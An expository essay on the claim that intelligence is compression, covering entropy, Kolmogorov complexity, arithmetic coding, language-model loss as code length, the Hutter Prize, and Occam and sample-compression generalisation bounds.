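# Is Intelligence Compression? The Argument, the Evidence and Clustering by Compression

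## What does it mean to say that intelligence is compression?

The compression claim is the view that intelligence is the ability to compress data, or is at least best understood as that ability. To compress data is to re-encode it in fewer bits (0s and 1s). Zip programs do this mechanically, and nobody considers them intelligent. The claim rests on the further idea that data can shrink only if it contains regularities, and that finding regularities is a large part of what people and animals do when they learn.

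The idea that intelligence is compression is older than computers. Gerard Wolff's *Information Compression, Intelligence, Computing, and Mathematics* (2013) traces it to the physicist Ernst Mach and the statistician Karl Pearson, who each held that scientific laws promote "economy of thought". The paper also extends the idea to perception, computing and mathematics. Its best-known modern advocates are computer scientists. Marcus Hutter pays a cash prize for compressing an extract of Wikipedia, and Matt Mahoney proposed text compression as a test for machines in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999). According to *Atomic Units of X* (Duggal, Ramanna and Vassiliades, 2026), Jürgen Schmidhuber explains curiosity by the progress a learner makes in compressing what it observes.

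### Lossless and lossy compression

Consider two strings of twenty letters:

ABABABABABABABABABAB

BAABBBABAAABABBAAABB

The upper string has a short description, "AB ten times". The lower one follows no evident rule, so the best way to pass it on is probably to spell it out. The saving is trivial at twenty letters but enormous at two million, because "AB a million times" is hardly longer than "AB ten times", while a patternless string of As and Bs still needs about one bit per letter.

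Both of these descriptions are lossless, which means a reader can rebuild the original exactly from either one. Lossy compression gives up exactness for a shorter description. "Ten As and ten Bs, mixed up" is a lossy description of the lower string. A reader who followed it would produce a similar string, but almost certainly not the same one. Common picture and music formats are lossy in this way, dropping detail that people hardly notice.

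Human memory is lossy too, but the debate about intelligence mostly concerns lossless compression. Hutter defends that choice in *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, the Hutter Prize's question-and-answer page, arguing that nobody can say in advance which details are noise. A typing error that swaps y and z may reveal the keyboard layout and so the writer's country, and a compressor that uses this connection saves bits. Also, anyone can make a lossy compressor lossless by adding a table of corrections.

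No lossless compressor can shorten every file. There are 2ⁿ different files of n bits but far fewer files that are appreciably shorter, and each file needs its own code so that the decompressor can tell them apart, so fewer than 0.4% of all possible files can shrink by even one byte (eight bits). Compression works in practice because the files people care about are very unlike the average possible file.

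### Code length and entropy

The code length of a piece of data is the number of bits that a given compressor or model needs to encode it. For text, researchers usually divide code length by the number of characters to get bits per character (BPC); a lower BPC means better compression. The Hutter Prize's page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, lists a September 2024 record that compressed one gigabyte of Wikipedia to 110,793,128 bytes. That is about 0.89 bits per byte of the original, and a byte in this file is roughly a character. This total includes the decompression program, because otherwise a program containing the whole file could achieve a compressed size of zero.

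Good codes give short codewords to common events and long ones to rare events. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, illustrates this with a race between eight horses whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for each of four outsiders, 1/64. Reporting the winner with a fixed-length code takes three bits. A better code spends one bit on the favourite, then two, three and four bits on the next horses, and six on each outsider. Averaged over many races it needs only two bits. In general an outcome of probability p deserves log₂(1/p) bits, and the average of this quantity over all outcomes is the entropy of the source, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948:

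H(X) = Σ p(x) · log₂(1/p(x))

Shannon proved that no uniquely decodable code can have an average length below the entropy, and that the best code's average length is within one bit of it. Arithmetic coding, which turns a model's probabilities into a code, gets very close to this limit on long messages.

Entropy describes a source of messages and is a poor measure of the information in any one message. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) point out in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* that a source with only two possible messages has an entropy of at most one bit, even if each message is a long and intricate text. Similarly, someone who only counts how often each digit of π occurs will mistake the digits for rolls of a ten-sided die and use more than 33 billion bits to encode the first ten billion, although a program of a few lines can print them all.

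### Kolmogorov complexity

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at a measure that applies to a single object. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and halts on a fixed universal computer, meaning a machine that can run any program. A million repetitions of AB have a tiny K, and so do ten billion digits of π. A string with no pattern at all has a K close to its own length, because the best program does little more than quote it. (Textbooks distinguish a "plain" from a "prefix" version of the measure. The two differ by an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the string's length.)

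A program that receives another string, y, as extra input may need fewer bits to produce x. The smallest number of bits such a program can have is the conditional complexity, K(x|y). It is very small when y is a copy of x, because the program only has to output y, and about as large as K(x) when y has no bearing on x. Kolmogorov wanted a measure that could apply to the information in a translation of a novel relative to the original. Clustering by compression compares files using the normalised compression distance, a computable stand-in for a distance based on conditional complexity.

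K seems to depend on the choice of computer, since a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. The invariance theorem limits the damage. Take the shortest Lisp program for x and put in front of it an interpreter for Lisp written in Python. The result is a Python program for x, and its extra length is just the length of the interpreter. The same trick works in the other direction. So the two complexities differ by at most a constant, and the constant is the same for every x:

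|K_Lisp(x) − K_Python(x)| ≤ c

*Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) also describes the constant as the length of an interpreter program. An interpreter may be many thousands of bits long, which is negligible compared with a gigabyte of text but much longer than a string of twenty letters. The complexity of a very short string therefore means little until we specify which computer runs the programs.

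There is a worse limitation, which is that no program can compute K for every string. The proof, which Bédard gives in full, turns an old paradox about "the smallest number that cannot be described in twenty syllables" into an argument about programs:

1. Suppose that some program M computes K(x) for any x.
2. Choose a large number B, and write a second program that uses M to go through all strings in order until it meets one whose complexity exceeds B. It prints that string and stops.
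3. This second program consists of M, a few fixed instructions and the number B. Writing B down takes only about 2·log₂(B) bits, so for a large enough B the whole program is shorter than B bits.
4. A program shorter than B bits has now printed a string that, by the way the search works, no program of B bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so M cannot exist.

K can still be approximated from above. When a file is compressed, the combined size of the compressed file and its decompressor is an upper bound on the file's K, up to a constant. The Hutter Prize record is such a bound. Nobody knows how far the true value is below the record, and even if a compressor reached the true value, we would have no way to tell from the result.

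### Three working definitions of intelligence

Intelligence, unlike compression, has no exact definition. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists many competing proposals. Three ideas of intelligence matter most here, and an argument that works for one can fail for another.

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) count an agent as intelligent to the extent that it can reach its goals in many different environments. They distilled this from ten definitions by psychologists, which mostly describe an individual dealing successfully with a partly unknown environment. The definition concerns only results, so how an agent works inside is irrelevant. It also requires action, so an agent that foresaw everything and did nothing would score badly. Their formal version, universal intelligence, weights each environment by its Kolmogorov complexity.

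Experimenters need something they can measure, so they often use the average score on a set of tests. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this average as a practical substitute for intelligence, taking language models' scores on 12 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in general knowledge, coding and mathematics. However, scores can rise without a matching rise in intelligence. The paper cites a case in which extra training on multiple-choice questions raised a model's results on multiple-choice tests by more than ten points but left its results on a general question-answering test unchanged.

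The remaining definition is efficiency at acquiring new skills. Under this definition, a system is judged by how much skill it gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and practice, on tasks its makers did not prepare it for. A chess program may beat every human and still rate low, because its skill came from its engineers or from millions of practice games and carries over to almost nothing else. Legg and Hutter are sympathetic to part of this. They think the ability to solve a hard problem at once reflects experience more than intelligence, and that most standard IQ tests measure knowledge and one-off problem solving when they should measure learning.

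### Four readings of the claim

"Intelligence is compression" can mean at least four things: that intelligence and compression are the same thing (identity), that anything that compresses well enough is intelligent (sufficiency), that anything intelligent must compress (necessity), or only that the two increase together (correlation). Identity implies both sufficiency and necessity, but correlation can hold even if the other three are false.

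Huang and colleagues attribute to several researchers, including Hutter and Mahoney, the view that intelligence and compression are more or less identical. But Hutter names two key concepts for a formal definition of intelligence, compression and utility maximisation (choosing the actions that best serve a goal), so his own wording does not equate intelligence with compression alone.

Experiments alone cannot settle whether intelligence is compression, because the claim is partly a proposal about how to use the word "intelligence". Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, borrows four criteria for such proposals from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: similarity to the ordinary concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Defining intelligence as one's time over 100 metres, for example, would be exact and simple but nothing like the ordinary concept. Compression does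 well on exactness, so the dispute is mainly about similarity, and the relevant evidence is clear cases of either intelligence or compression without the other. Chen finds a gap of this kind in definitions based on prediction, which is closely related to compression, because they leave out how a prediction leads to behaviour or benefit.

*AGI as Second Being* (2025) raises a different objection. It calls compression a tool of intelligence rather than its essence, because compressors presuppose structures such as syntax, and because Newton's "force" and Einstein's "curved spacetime" were new concepts rather than refinements of old descriptions. These examples damage the compression view less than they seem to, since a defender can answer that a concept like force was worth adopting because it allowed a much shorter description of many motions. It is harder to explain where the concept came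 from.

Hutter states the sufficiency reading outright, writing that "Lossless compression implies AI". He illustrates it with the exercise of filling in missing words. Some gaps in an encyclopaedia article can be filled by simple pattern matching, others require grammar, and one of his examples requires the reader to count. He argues that each further saving therefore requires more understanding. Evidence for this reading would be general abilities that appeared in systems as their code lengths fell, without anyone building them in. An excellent compressor that was useless at everything else would be evidence against it.

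There is no agreed value for "enough" compression. Mahoney used 1.3 bits per character, an upper bound derived from human guessing experiments on English, as a threshold that no program had reached in 1999. The current Hutter Prize record is well below that figure, though on a different kind of text, and nobody considers the winning program a general intelligence. Defenders can point to lower estimates of human performance, around 0.6 bits, but lowering the threshold whenever a program passes it makes the claim hard to test. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) suggests more modestly that compression always reflects some sensitivity to structure, but that the amount of compression does not determine what the system has understood.

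An intelligent system that does not compress would refute the claim that compression is necessary for intelligence. Philosophers have long discussed one candidate, a giant look-up table that stores an answer to every possible question. Legg and Hutter, considering this objection to Turing's conversation test, grant that such a table is logically possible, though far too large to build. Calling the table intelligent means giving up the claim, but denying that it is intelligent because it contains no compressed model of its subject makes compression part of the definition of intelligence, so evidence can no longer test the claim. The claim is safer if it covers only systems with limited memory and experience, which cannot store an answer to every question. It can then be tested by looking for compression in the people, animals and machines that everyone agrees are intelligent.

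The weakest version of the claim, and the easiest to check, is that compression and intelligence are correlated. Huang and colleagues measured code length and ability in 31 language models and found an almost straight-line relation. The correlation may have a common cause, such as the amount of data and computing power behind each model, so it is more informative to study systems that compress equally well but differ in ability, and to make comparisons on data other than text. The language objection is that human writing already contains the products of human thought in its structure, so the link between compressing it and seeming intelligent may owe more to language than to intelligence in general.

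## Why is predicting data the same task as compressing it?

Researchers can turn any predictor that outputs probabilities into a lossless compressor, and any lossless compressor into a predictor. This lets them measure the code lengths of language models, which predict text but contain no compression program. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026) divides every compression method into modelling, which finds the regularities in the data, and coding, which converts the result into bits. Coding is close to a solved problem, so good compressors differ from bad ones almost entirely in their models.

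### Arithmetic coding

Arithmetic coding represents a whole message as a single number between 0 and 1. Suppose the message is BAD, in a language with eight letters, A to H. A model gives B a probability of 1/2 as the first letter, A a probability of 1/4 after B, and D a probability of 1/8 after BA.

1. The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the eight letters in alphabetical order, with widths equal to their probabilities. If A has probability 1/4 and B has 1/2, then B's share runs from 0.25 to 0.75. The encoder keeps this share and discards the rest.
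2. The model now gives new probabilities for the letter after B, and the encoder divides the remaining interval in the same way. A gets the first quarter of it, from 0.25 to 0.375.
3. After BA, suppose that A, B, C and D each have probability 1/8. D's share is then the fourth eighth of what remains, from 0.296875 to 0.3125.
4. The encoder looks for the shortest string of binary digits that identifies this interval. Every number that starts with 0.010011 in binary lies inside it, so the compressed message is 010011.

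The final interval has a width of 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64, and singling out one of 64 equal intervals takes log₂ 64 = 6 bits. A model with no information about the language would give every letter a probability of 1/8. The interval would then shrink to 1/512, and the code would take 9 bits, 001000011, which is the three-bit numbers of the letters written in a row. The same encoder produced both results, so the three bits saved are entirely due to better prediction.

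To decode, the receiver runs the same model. The number 0.010011 falls in B's share, so the message begins with B. The receiver feeds B to the model, gets the same new probabilities as the sender did, and decodes the next symbol the same way. The receiver has to know where to stop, either from an agreed length or from a symbol that marks the end.

Multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding their logarithms, so for a message x of n symbols the code length is

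L(x) = Σ log₂(1/p(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁)), summed over i = 1 to n,

plus a small overhead. The overhead arises because real probabilities are seldom neat powers of two. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, encode the letters AIXI with less convenient probabilities, and their encoder has to keep adding digits until the code fits wholly inside the final interval. This costs less than two bits for the entire message, however long it is. Older methods such as Huffman coding spend a whole number of bits on each symbol, which is wasteful when a model is nearly certain. A hundred symbols predicted with probability 0.99 need about 1.5 bits between them under arithmetic coding, but at least 100 bits if each has its own codeword.

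Confident mistakes make the compressed data longer. A symbol that the model assigned a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten bits to encode when it occurs, and a symbol assigned a probability of zero can't be encoded.

### From compressor to predictor

The reverse direction, from compression to prediction, rests on Kraft's inequality. If a receiver can tell a code's codewords apart as they arrive, the code cannot give every message a short codeword. Specifically, the sum of 2^(−ℓ(x)) over all messages x is at most 1, where ℓ(x) is the length of the codeword for x in bits. Probabilities also cannot sum to more than 1, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains that codes therefore correspond to probability distributions. A compressor that encodes a message in ten bits in effect assigns it a probability of 1/1,024.

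To predict the next symbol with a compressor, append each candidate b to the text so far and see how much the compressed size grows:

p(b | x) = 2^(ℓ(x) − ℓ(xb)),

rescaled if necessary so that the probabilities sum to one. A letter that adds one bit gets probability 1/2, and a letter that adds three bits gets 1/8.

Delétang and colleagues turned gzip, the common file compressor, into a predictor and used it to generate data one byte at a time. The results were noisy, partly because gzip saves space by referring back to repeated strings. A continuation may therefore compress well as a whole string even when its first byte alone doesn't stand out from the alternatives. The correspondence between prediction and compression is mathematically exact, but it does not make every compressor a useful predictor of single symbols.

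### Training loss as code length

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program then penalises it by the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This is exactly the number of bits that arithmetic coding would spend on that token. The average penalty is the cross-entropy loss. If the text comes from a source with true probabilities p and the model's probabilities are q, its expected value is

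H(p, q) = Σ p(x) · log₂(1/q(x)) = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

H(p) is the entropy of the source, the lowest expected loss any model can achieve. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the expected number of extra bits the model needs because its probabilities are wrong. In the race with eight horses described earlier, the entropy is two bits, and a model that gives all the horses equal probabilities needs three, so its divergence is one bit. Training cannot change the entropy of the text, so it can lower the expected loss only by reducing the divergence. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, concludes that training a language model directly optimises its ability to encode text in few bits.

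Two conversions lead from the loss to bits per character. Most software uses natural logarithms, so the loss has to be divided by ln 2 (about 0.693) to give bits. Also, every model has its own way of cutting text into tokens, and a model with long tokens has more to predict at each step. Huang and colleagues therefore add up the bits for all N tokens of a text and divide by its T characters:

BPC = (1/T) · Σ log₂(1/p(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁)), summed over i = 1 to N.

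For example, a loss of 2.0 nats per token is 2.89 bits per token, which at 4.5 characters per token is 0.64 BPC. A model with a lower loss of 1.6 nats per token but only three characters per token compresses worse, at 0.77 BPC.

### Shannon's guessing game

Claude Shannon used the link between prediction and compression long before language models existed. His 1951 paper *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* describes experiments in which a person guessed an unfamiliar text letter by letter, with the space counted as a 27th letter. In one passage, the person had one guess at each letter before being told the answer, and got 89 of 129 right. The mistakes clustered at the beginnings of words and syllables.

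Shannon then rewrote the passage with a dash for every letter the person had guessed correctly, keeping only the letters they had missed. An identical twin of the guesser could restore the original from this reduced text, because the twin would make the same guesses. Each dash would mean that the guess was right, and each remaining letter would correct a wrong one. The decoder's copy of the model has the same role in arithmetic coding.

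In another version the person kept guessing until the letter was right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. Of 102 letters, 79 took one guess and only eight took more than five. In the word "reverse", the R took 15 guesses and the V took 17, but the last four letters took five guesses between them. A string of numbers that consists mostly of 1s is easy to compress. If q_r is the share of letters that took r guesses, the entropy H of the text lies between two bounds:

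Σ r · (q_r − q_(r+1)) · log₂ r ≤ H ≤ Σ q_r · log₂(1/q_r).

Shannon estimated that the entropy of English is between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter when the preceding 100 letters are known. Random text drawn from 27 symbols (the 26 letters and the space) would need about 4.8 bits per symbol, so he put the redundancy of English, the share of the text determined by the language's structure, at roughly 75%.

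The human thresholds for text compression are based on these figures, which are rough. The 100-letter result comes from 100 guesses at passages from one biography of Thomas Jefferson. The order of a person's guesses also doesn't show how confident the person was, since a correct first guess may have been nearly certain or just the best of many poor options. In *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, Mahoney describes how Thomas Cover and Roger King tried to fix this in 1978 by having people bet on the next letter. Their combined result of 1.3 bits per character is probably too high, because people tend to overrate unlikely outcomes. Mahoney instead ran the guessing game on computer models whose code lengths were known, to see where the true value tends to fall between the bounds. He estimated that English has at most 1.1 bits per character.

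A language model outputs its probabilities directly, so it avoids this problem. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) repeated the game with four fairly small models. With 100 characters of context, the models' code lengths were within Shannon's bounds. They kept decreasing slowly as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, far more than Shannon's guesser ever saw.

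### Does the size of the model count?

Arithmetic coding works only if the receiver has the model, so someone has to send it. Including the model in the compressed size makes an enormous difference. Delétang and colleagues compressed one gigabyte of Wikipedia with Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts). At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 140 gigabytes. Tommy He's *tufazip* (2026) describes a compressor that handles the same file by a different rule.

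| Compressor | What counts towards the total | Total, as % of the original |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | Output and a very small program | 32.3 |
| Chinchilla 70B | Output only | 8.3 |
| Chinchilla 70B | Output and model weights | 14,008.3 |
| tufazip | Output, decoder and a small starting model | 10.5 |

Chinchilla's output is therefore about a quarter the size of gzip's if its weights are left out, and more than 400 times the size if they are counted. The first figure may be too favorable, because Chinchilla's training text included Wikipedia and it may have seen some of the articles before. But Chinchilla had to work on pieces of 2,048 bytes, and under that restriction gzip only shrinks the text to 48.1% of its original size. If the rates in the table held for more text of the same kind, Chinchilla would overtake gzip, weights included, after about 580 gigabytes. Huang and colleagues leave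 the weights out because their size becomes negligible when spread over enough text.

If a model's size isn't counted in the compressed total, the model can memorise a small dataset, which is why the Hutter Prize counts the size of the decompression program. Neural networks can learn even completely random labels for a set of training pictures. A receiver who already had such a network would need almost no further bits to recover the labels, because the information is stored in the network's weights.

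A two-part code closes this loophole by charging for both parts:

L = L(model) + L(data | model).

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) considers a standard set of 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits. The receiver has the pictures, and the sender has to transmit which digit each one shows. Without a model, this takes 199,000 bits. A two-part code, which sends a network and then the labels encoded using its predictions, took more than 8.6 million bits with an accurate network, nearly all of them for the weights. By this measure the network didn't compress the labels at all, even though it classified over 98% of new pictures correctly.

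With an online code, also called a prequential code, the receiver trains its own copy of the network, so the sender never has to send the weights. Both start with the same untrained network and the same training program, including its random choices. The sender encodes the first batch of data with the untrained network. Once the receiver has decoded it, both train their networks on it, arrive at identical weights, and use them for the next batch. Blier and Ollivier used this method to encode the digits in only 4,100 bits, about 2% of the number needed without a model.

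The model still adds to the length of the online code, because a half-trained network encodes the early batches badly. Suppose a learner needs 5 bits per character for the first thousand characters of a text, 3 for the next thousand and 2 for the remaining 8,000. The online code takes 24,000 bits, whereas the finished model would have encoded the whole text in 20,000. Yang and colleagues call the difference, here 4,000 bits, the regret. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats it as an estimate of the length of the final model's description. By this measure, a simple model is one that a learner can pick up from few examples. The estimate depends on the training method as well as the data. Blier and Ollivier found that large networks can do worse than no model at all on the first few batches and then take a long time to make up the loss.

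Tufazip is an online code for text. Its network has 163 million parameters, which at two bytes each would take up 326 megabytes, slightly more than gzip's entire output. The compressed file contains only a 4.33-megabyte starting model, and the decoder repeats the rest of the training. This saves space but takes more computing time. *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* (Downing, 2026) reports that compression and decompression each take about a week on two top-end Nvidia processors. Contests differ on whether to limit computation. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs by size alone, while the Hutter Prize also sets limits of roughly 50 hours and ten gigabytes of memory.

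An online code could in principle be used with a large language model too. *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models* (2024) describes a procedure in which the sender transmits the training code, then each batch of training text encoded with the current model. The total compressed length is the length of the training code plus the sum of the losses during training. This total doesn't include the model's parameters, so even a very large model may be an excellent compressor of the huge text it learned from.

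The right rule depends on the question. Code length that excludes the model measures how well a system predicts now, regardless of how much training that took. The online code also counts the extra bits needed while the system is still learning, so systems that predict well after few examples get shorter codes. That brings it closer to the definition of intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills, although a system with a lot of built-in knowledge can still score well.

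### From prediction to intelligence

The equivalence proves that if the receiver already has two models, the one that gives a text higher probability compresses it better. This holds for every predictor, including gzip and a table of letter frequencies. Language models are therefore compressors, but that alone doesn't show whether they are intelligent. Concluding that they are requires a further premise, such as Hutter's view that each additional reduction in size requires more understanding.

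Every bit counts equally toward code length, which is one reason to doubt that premise. If a model needs 2,000 bits to encode a page of mathematics that ends in a one-digit answer, calculating the answer saves at most 3.3 bits over guessing the digit at random. That is less than 0.2% of the total, and a slightly better grasp of spelling could save as much. When Scheibner and colleagues followed a model through its training, its use of nearby text soon came close to its final level, while its use of distant text improved much more slowly and by small amounts. Defenders of the compression claim can reply that they would expect this. Once a model has made the easy savings, only the hard ones are left, so a small difference in code length between two good models may reflect a large difference in ability, though experiments are needed to show whether it does.

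Prediction also differs from action. Delétang and colleagues note that good compression does not guarantee that a model will generate good text from its own predictions, since small errors can accumulate. Even perfect prediction may be the wrong goal. A model that perfectly predicted beginners' chess games would predict their blunders, and to play well it would have to choose moves for their consequences instead of their likelihood.

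## In what sense is learning compression?

Arithmetic coding shows that a trained predictor can compress data. Learning is the earlier step, in which a system uses a limited number of examples to work out what to expect in new cases. If it succeeds, researchers say that it generalises. Several theorems link generalisation to compression. Most of them show that a learner that has compressed its examples far enough will probably do well on new ones, but not the converse.

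### The Occam theorem

Suppose a learner receives m emails, each labelled as spam or not spam, and finds a rule that gives the correct label for every one. The rule may have picked up a real difference, or it may fit by luck. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987), in *Occam's Razor*, showed that luck is an unlikely explanation if the rule is short. In its simplest form, the theorem concerns a rule that fits all m examples and takes L bits to write down. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the share of new cases that the rule gets wrong obeys

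error ≤ (L · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

The name comes from the old maxim that simpler explanations are preferable. The proof, which Kearns and Vazirani's textbook chapter *Occam's Razor* sets out in a more general form, is short:

1. Take a rule whose true error is greater than ε. It fits one random example with a probability below 1 − ε, so it fits m independent examples with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
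2. There are at most 2^L rules of L bits. The probability that any of the bad ones fits all the examples is therefore below 2^L · e^(−εm).
3. Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula.

With L = 1,000, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the error is at most (693 + 4.6)/10,000, or about 7%. A rule that errs 7% of the time has a chance of less than 1 in 10³⁰⁴ of fitting all 10,000 examples, and only about 10³⁰¹ rules are short enough to be candidates. With L = 10,000, the limit on the error rises to about 69%, which is nearly useless because tossing a coin would get only half the cases wrong.

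A short rule compresses the labels, because anyone who has the emails and the rule can restore them. The 10,000 yes-or-no labels take up 10,000 bits, so a 1,000-bit rule compresses them to a tenth of their size, while a 10,000-bit rule saves no space. Apart from the small term for δ, the limit on the error is 0.69 times the ratio of compressed to original size. Kearns and Vazirani contrast a short rule with a look-up table that stores every example and gives an arbitrary answer to everything else. The table fits perfectly, but it is longer than the labels it replaces, and nobody would expect it to predict the labels of new examples.

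The learner does not have to know in advance how long its rule will be. If the rules are written in a code that satisfies Kraft's inequality, each rule of length L can have a share 2^(−L) · δ of the permitted failure probability, and the shares add up to no more than δ. The same formula then holds for rules of every length at once. The learner also does not have to find the shortest rule, which is often computationally infeasible. But the examples must be independent draws from the same source as the later cases, and the code must be chosen before the learner sees the examples.

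Li, Tromp and Vitányi's *Sharpening Occam's Razor* summarizes the theorem by saying that in order to learn "it suffices to compress". In 1990, Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt proved a partial converse, that compression is also necessary for learning many classes of rules. If a learner needs only a few examples to get nearly all the rest right, then those examples and a list of the exceptions determine all the labels, and together they are a much shorter description than the full set.

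### Sample compression schemes

Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth proposed in 1986 that a rule could be described by examples instead of bits. Suppose a learner is given points on a map, labeled positive if they lie inside an unknown rectangle with sides running north–south and east–west. The learner can draw the smallest such rectangle around all the positive points. This rectangle is determined by at most four of them: the northernmost, southernmost, easternmost and westernmost. The learner can therefore throw away the rest of the data and still recover every label.

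In a sample compression scheme, a compressor keeps at most k of the labelled examples, and perhaps a few extra bits, and a reconstructor turns them into a rule that is correct on the whole original sample. Littlestone and Warmuth proved that any such scheme generalises. The rule is built without the discarded examples, so they serve as a test that it has passed. With 10,000 points there are about 4 × 10¹⁴ ways of choosing up to four, and the same counting argument as before limits the rectangle's error to about 0.4%, again with 99% confidence.

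Counting bits alone could not have given this result, because a rectangle's sides can lie anywhere and specifying their exact positions may take infinitely many digits. *List Sample Compression and Uniform Convergence* (2024) describes the bit-counting version of Occam's razor as sound but incomplete, meaning that its guarantees are never false but don't cover every rule that can be learned.

Littlestone and Warmuth also asked the reverse question, whether everything learnable has a compression scheme of bounded size. A class of rules with two labels is learnable exactly when its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the rules in the class can label in every possible way, which is four for the rectangles. Almost thirty years later, *Sample compression schemes for VC classes* (Moran and Yehudayoff, 2015) proved that every class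 with a finite VC dimension d has a scheme whose size depends only on d. The compressor picks out several small groups of examples, and the reconstructor learns one rule from each group and labels each point by majority vote. With the right groups, the majority is correct on every example in the sample, however large the sample is.

The number of examples their scheme retains can be exponential in d. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reduces it to the order of d² log² d. A system of AI agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon found the proof autonomously. Sally Floyd and Warmuth conjectured in 1995 that a number proportional to d is always enough, but this is still an open question.

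So learnability and compressibility are equivalent for yes-or-no questions, but this strict equivalence fails when the number of possible labels is unlimited. *Multiclass Learnability Does Not Imply Sample Compression* (Pabbaraju, 2023) constructs a learnable class for which the number of retained examples has to grow with the sample. The number may need to grow only slowly, and *On statistical learning via the lens of compression* (David, Moran and Yehudayoff, 2016) shows that learnability is still equivalent, in a looser sense, to compression to roughly the logarithm of the sample size.

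This is also a weaker kind of compression than a zip program performs, because the reconstructor can restore the labels of points it receives but not the points themselves. The theorems show only that a compressed form exists, not that a learner has to produce it, and they put no limit on the computing time needed to find it.

### Minimum description length

The Occam theorem as stated above requires a rule that fits the data perfectly, but real measurements contain noise. Minimum description length (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, deals with this by choosing the model that gives the shortest total two-part code.

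An invented example has 20 measurements that lie roughly along a curve. The candidate models are polynomials, and each coefficient takes 10 bits. The rest of the code records how far each measurement is from the polynomial. If these errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of s units, where one unit is the precision of the instrument, each error takes about log₂(4.13 · s) bits.

| Curve | Bits for coefficients | Typical miss (units) | Bits for misses | Total |
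|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal line | 10 | 64 | 161 | 171 |
| Sloping line | 20 | 16 | 121 | 141 |
| Quadratic | 30 | 4 | 81 | 111 |
| Cubic | 40 | 3.8 | 79 | 119 |
| Degree 19 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

MDL picks the quadratic. The cubic fits slightly better, which saves two bits on the misses, but its extra coefficient takes ten. A polynomial of degree 19 can pass through all 20 points, but it needs more bits to describe the data than the horizontal line does, even on the generous assumption that 10 bits per coefficient are enough for an exact fit. It would also swing wildly between the points and predict new measurements badly.

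The choice can change with more data. The cubic saves about 0.07 bits per measurement, so if its advantage is real, it will overtake the quadratic after about 140 measurements. For this reason, defenders of MDL such as Peter Grünwald describe the preference for short descriptions as a strategy for learning from limited data, so they do not have to claim that the world is simple.

Hurwitz and colleagues show that minimising the two-part total is the same as choosing the most probable model given the data, if a model of L bits has a prior probability of 2^(−L). Someone who designs a code for models is therefore also deciding, before seeing any data, how plausible each model is.

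### Bounds for large language models

A version of the Occam theorem also exists for models that make some mistakes on their training data. For an error rate, it limits the gap between the errors on training data and on new data to

√((L · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

With the earlier figures of 1,000 bits and 10,000 examples, the gap is at most 19 percentage points. For a neural network with billions of parameters, L looks too large for the formula to be useful, and for a long time the formula gave only vacuous bounds, which are no lower than the error of random guessing. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes how researchers got around this from 2018 onwards by compressing trained networks, for instance by storing each parameter with fewer bits, and using the compressed size as L.

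The first such bounds for language models treated each document as one example. The models had hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so they had to be compressed more than a hundredfold, which severely impaired them, according to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025). That paper instead counts tokens, of which there are far more, and studies models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that makes the best use of a given amount of computation. For a typical model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, stored at three bits per parameter, its bound limits the expected loss to 1.8 nats per token above the training loss, which is about 2. Guessing at random would give a loss of about 11 nats, so a guarantee of 3.8 is informative, though far from tight.

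*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a much shorter description. The online code has to transmit the exact training text, including details that no model could predict. In requential coding, a student model generates candidate batches of text, and a teacher model trained on real text selects the batch on which the student trains next. The receiver can generate the same candidates from the same random seed, so the sender transmits only the number of the selected batch. This takes few bits when the student and teacher nearly agree.

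Models trained at the efficient ratio had codes of about one bit per parameter by this method, and the guarantee for billion-parameter models was the best so far. The guarantee also improved with scale. Among models with equal loss, the larger ones had shorter codes despite having more parameters, which fits the compression view well, since the number of parameters is a poor measure of how much a network has learned. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same text, its code kept growing and the guarantee was best after about one pass, as expected if later passes mostly add memorised detail.

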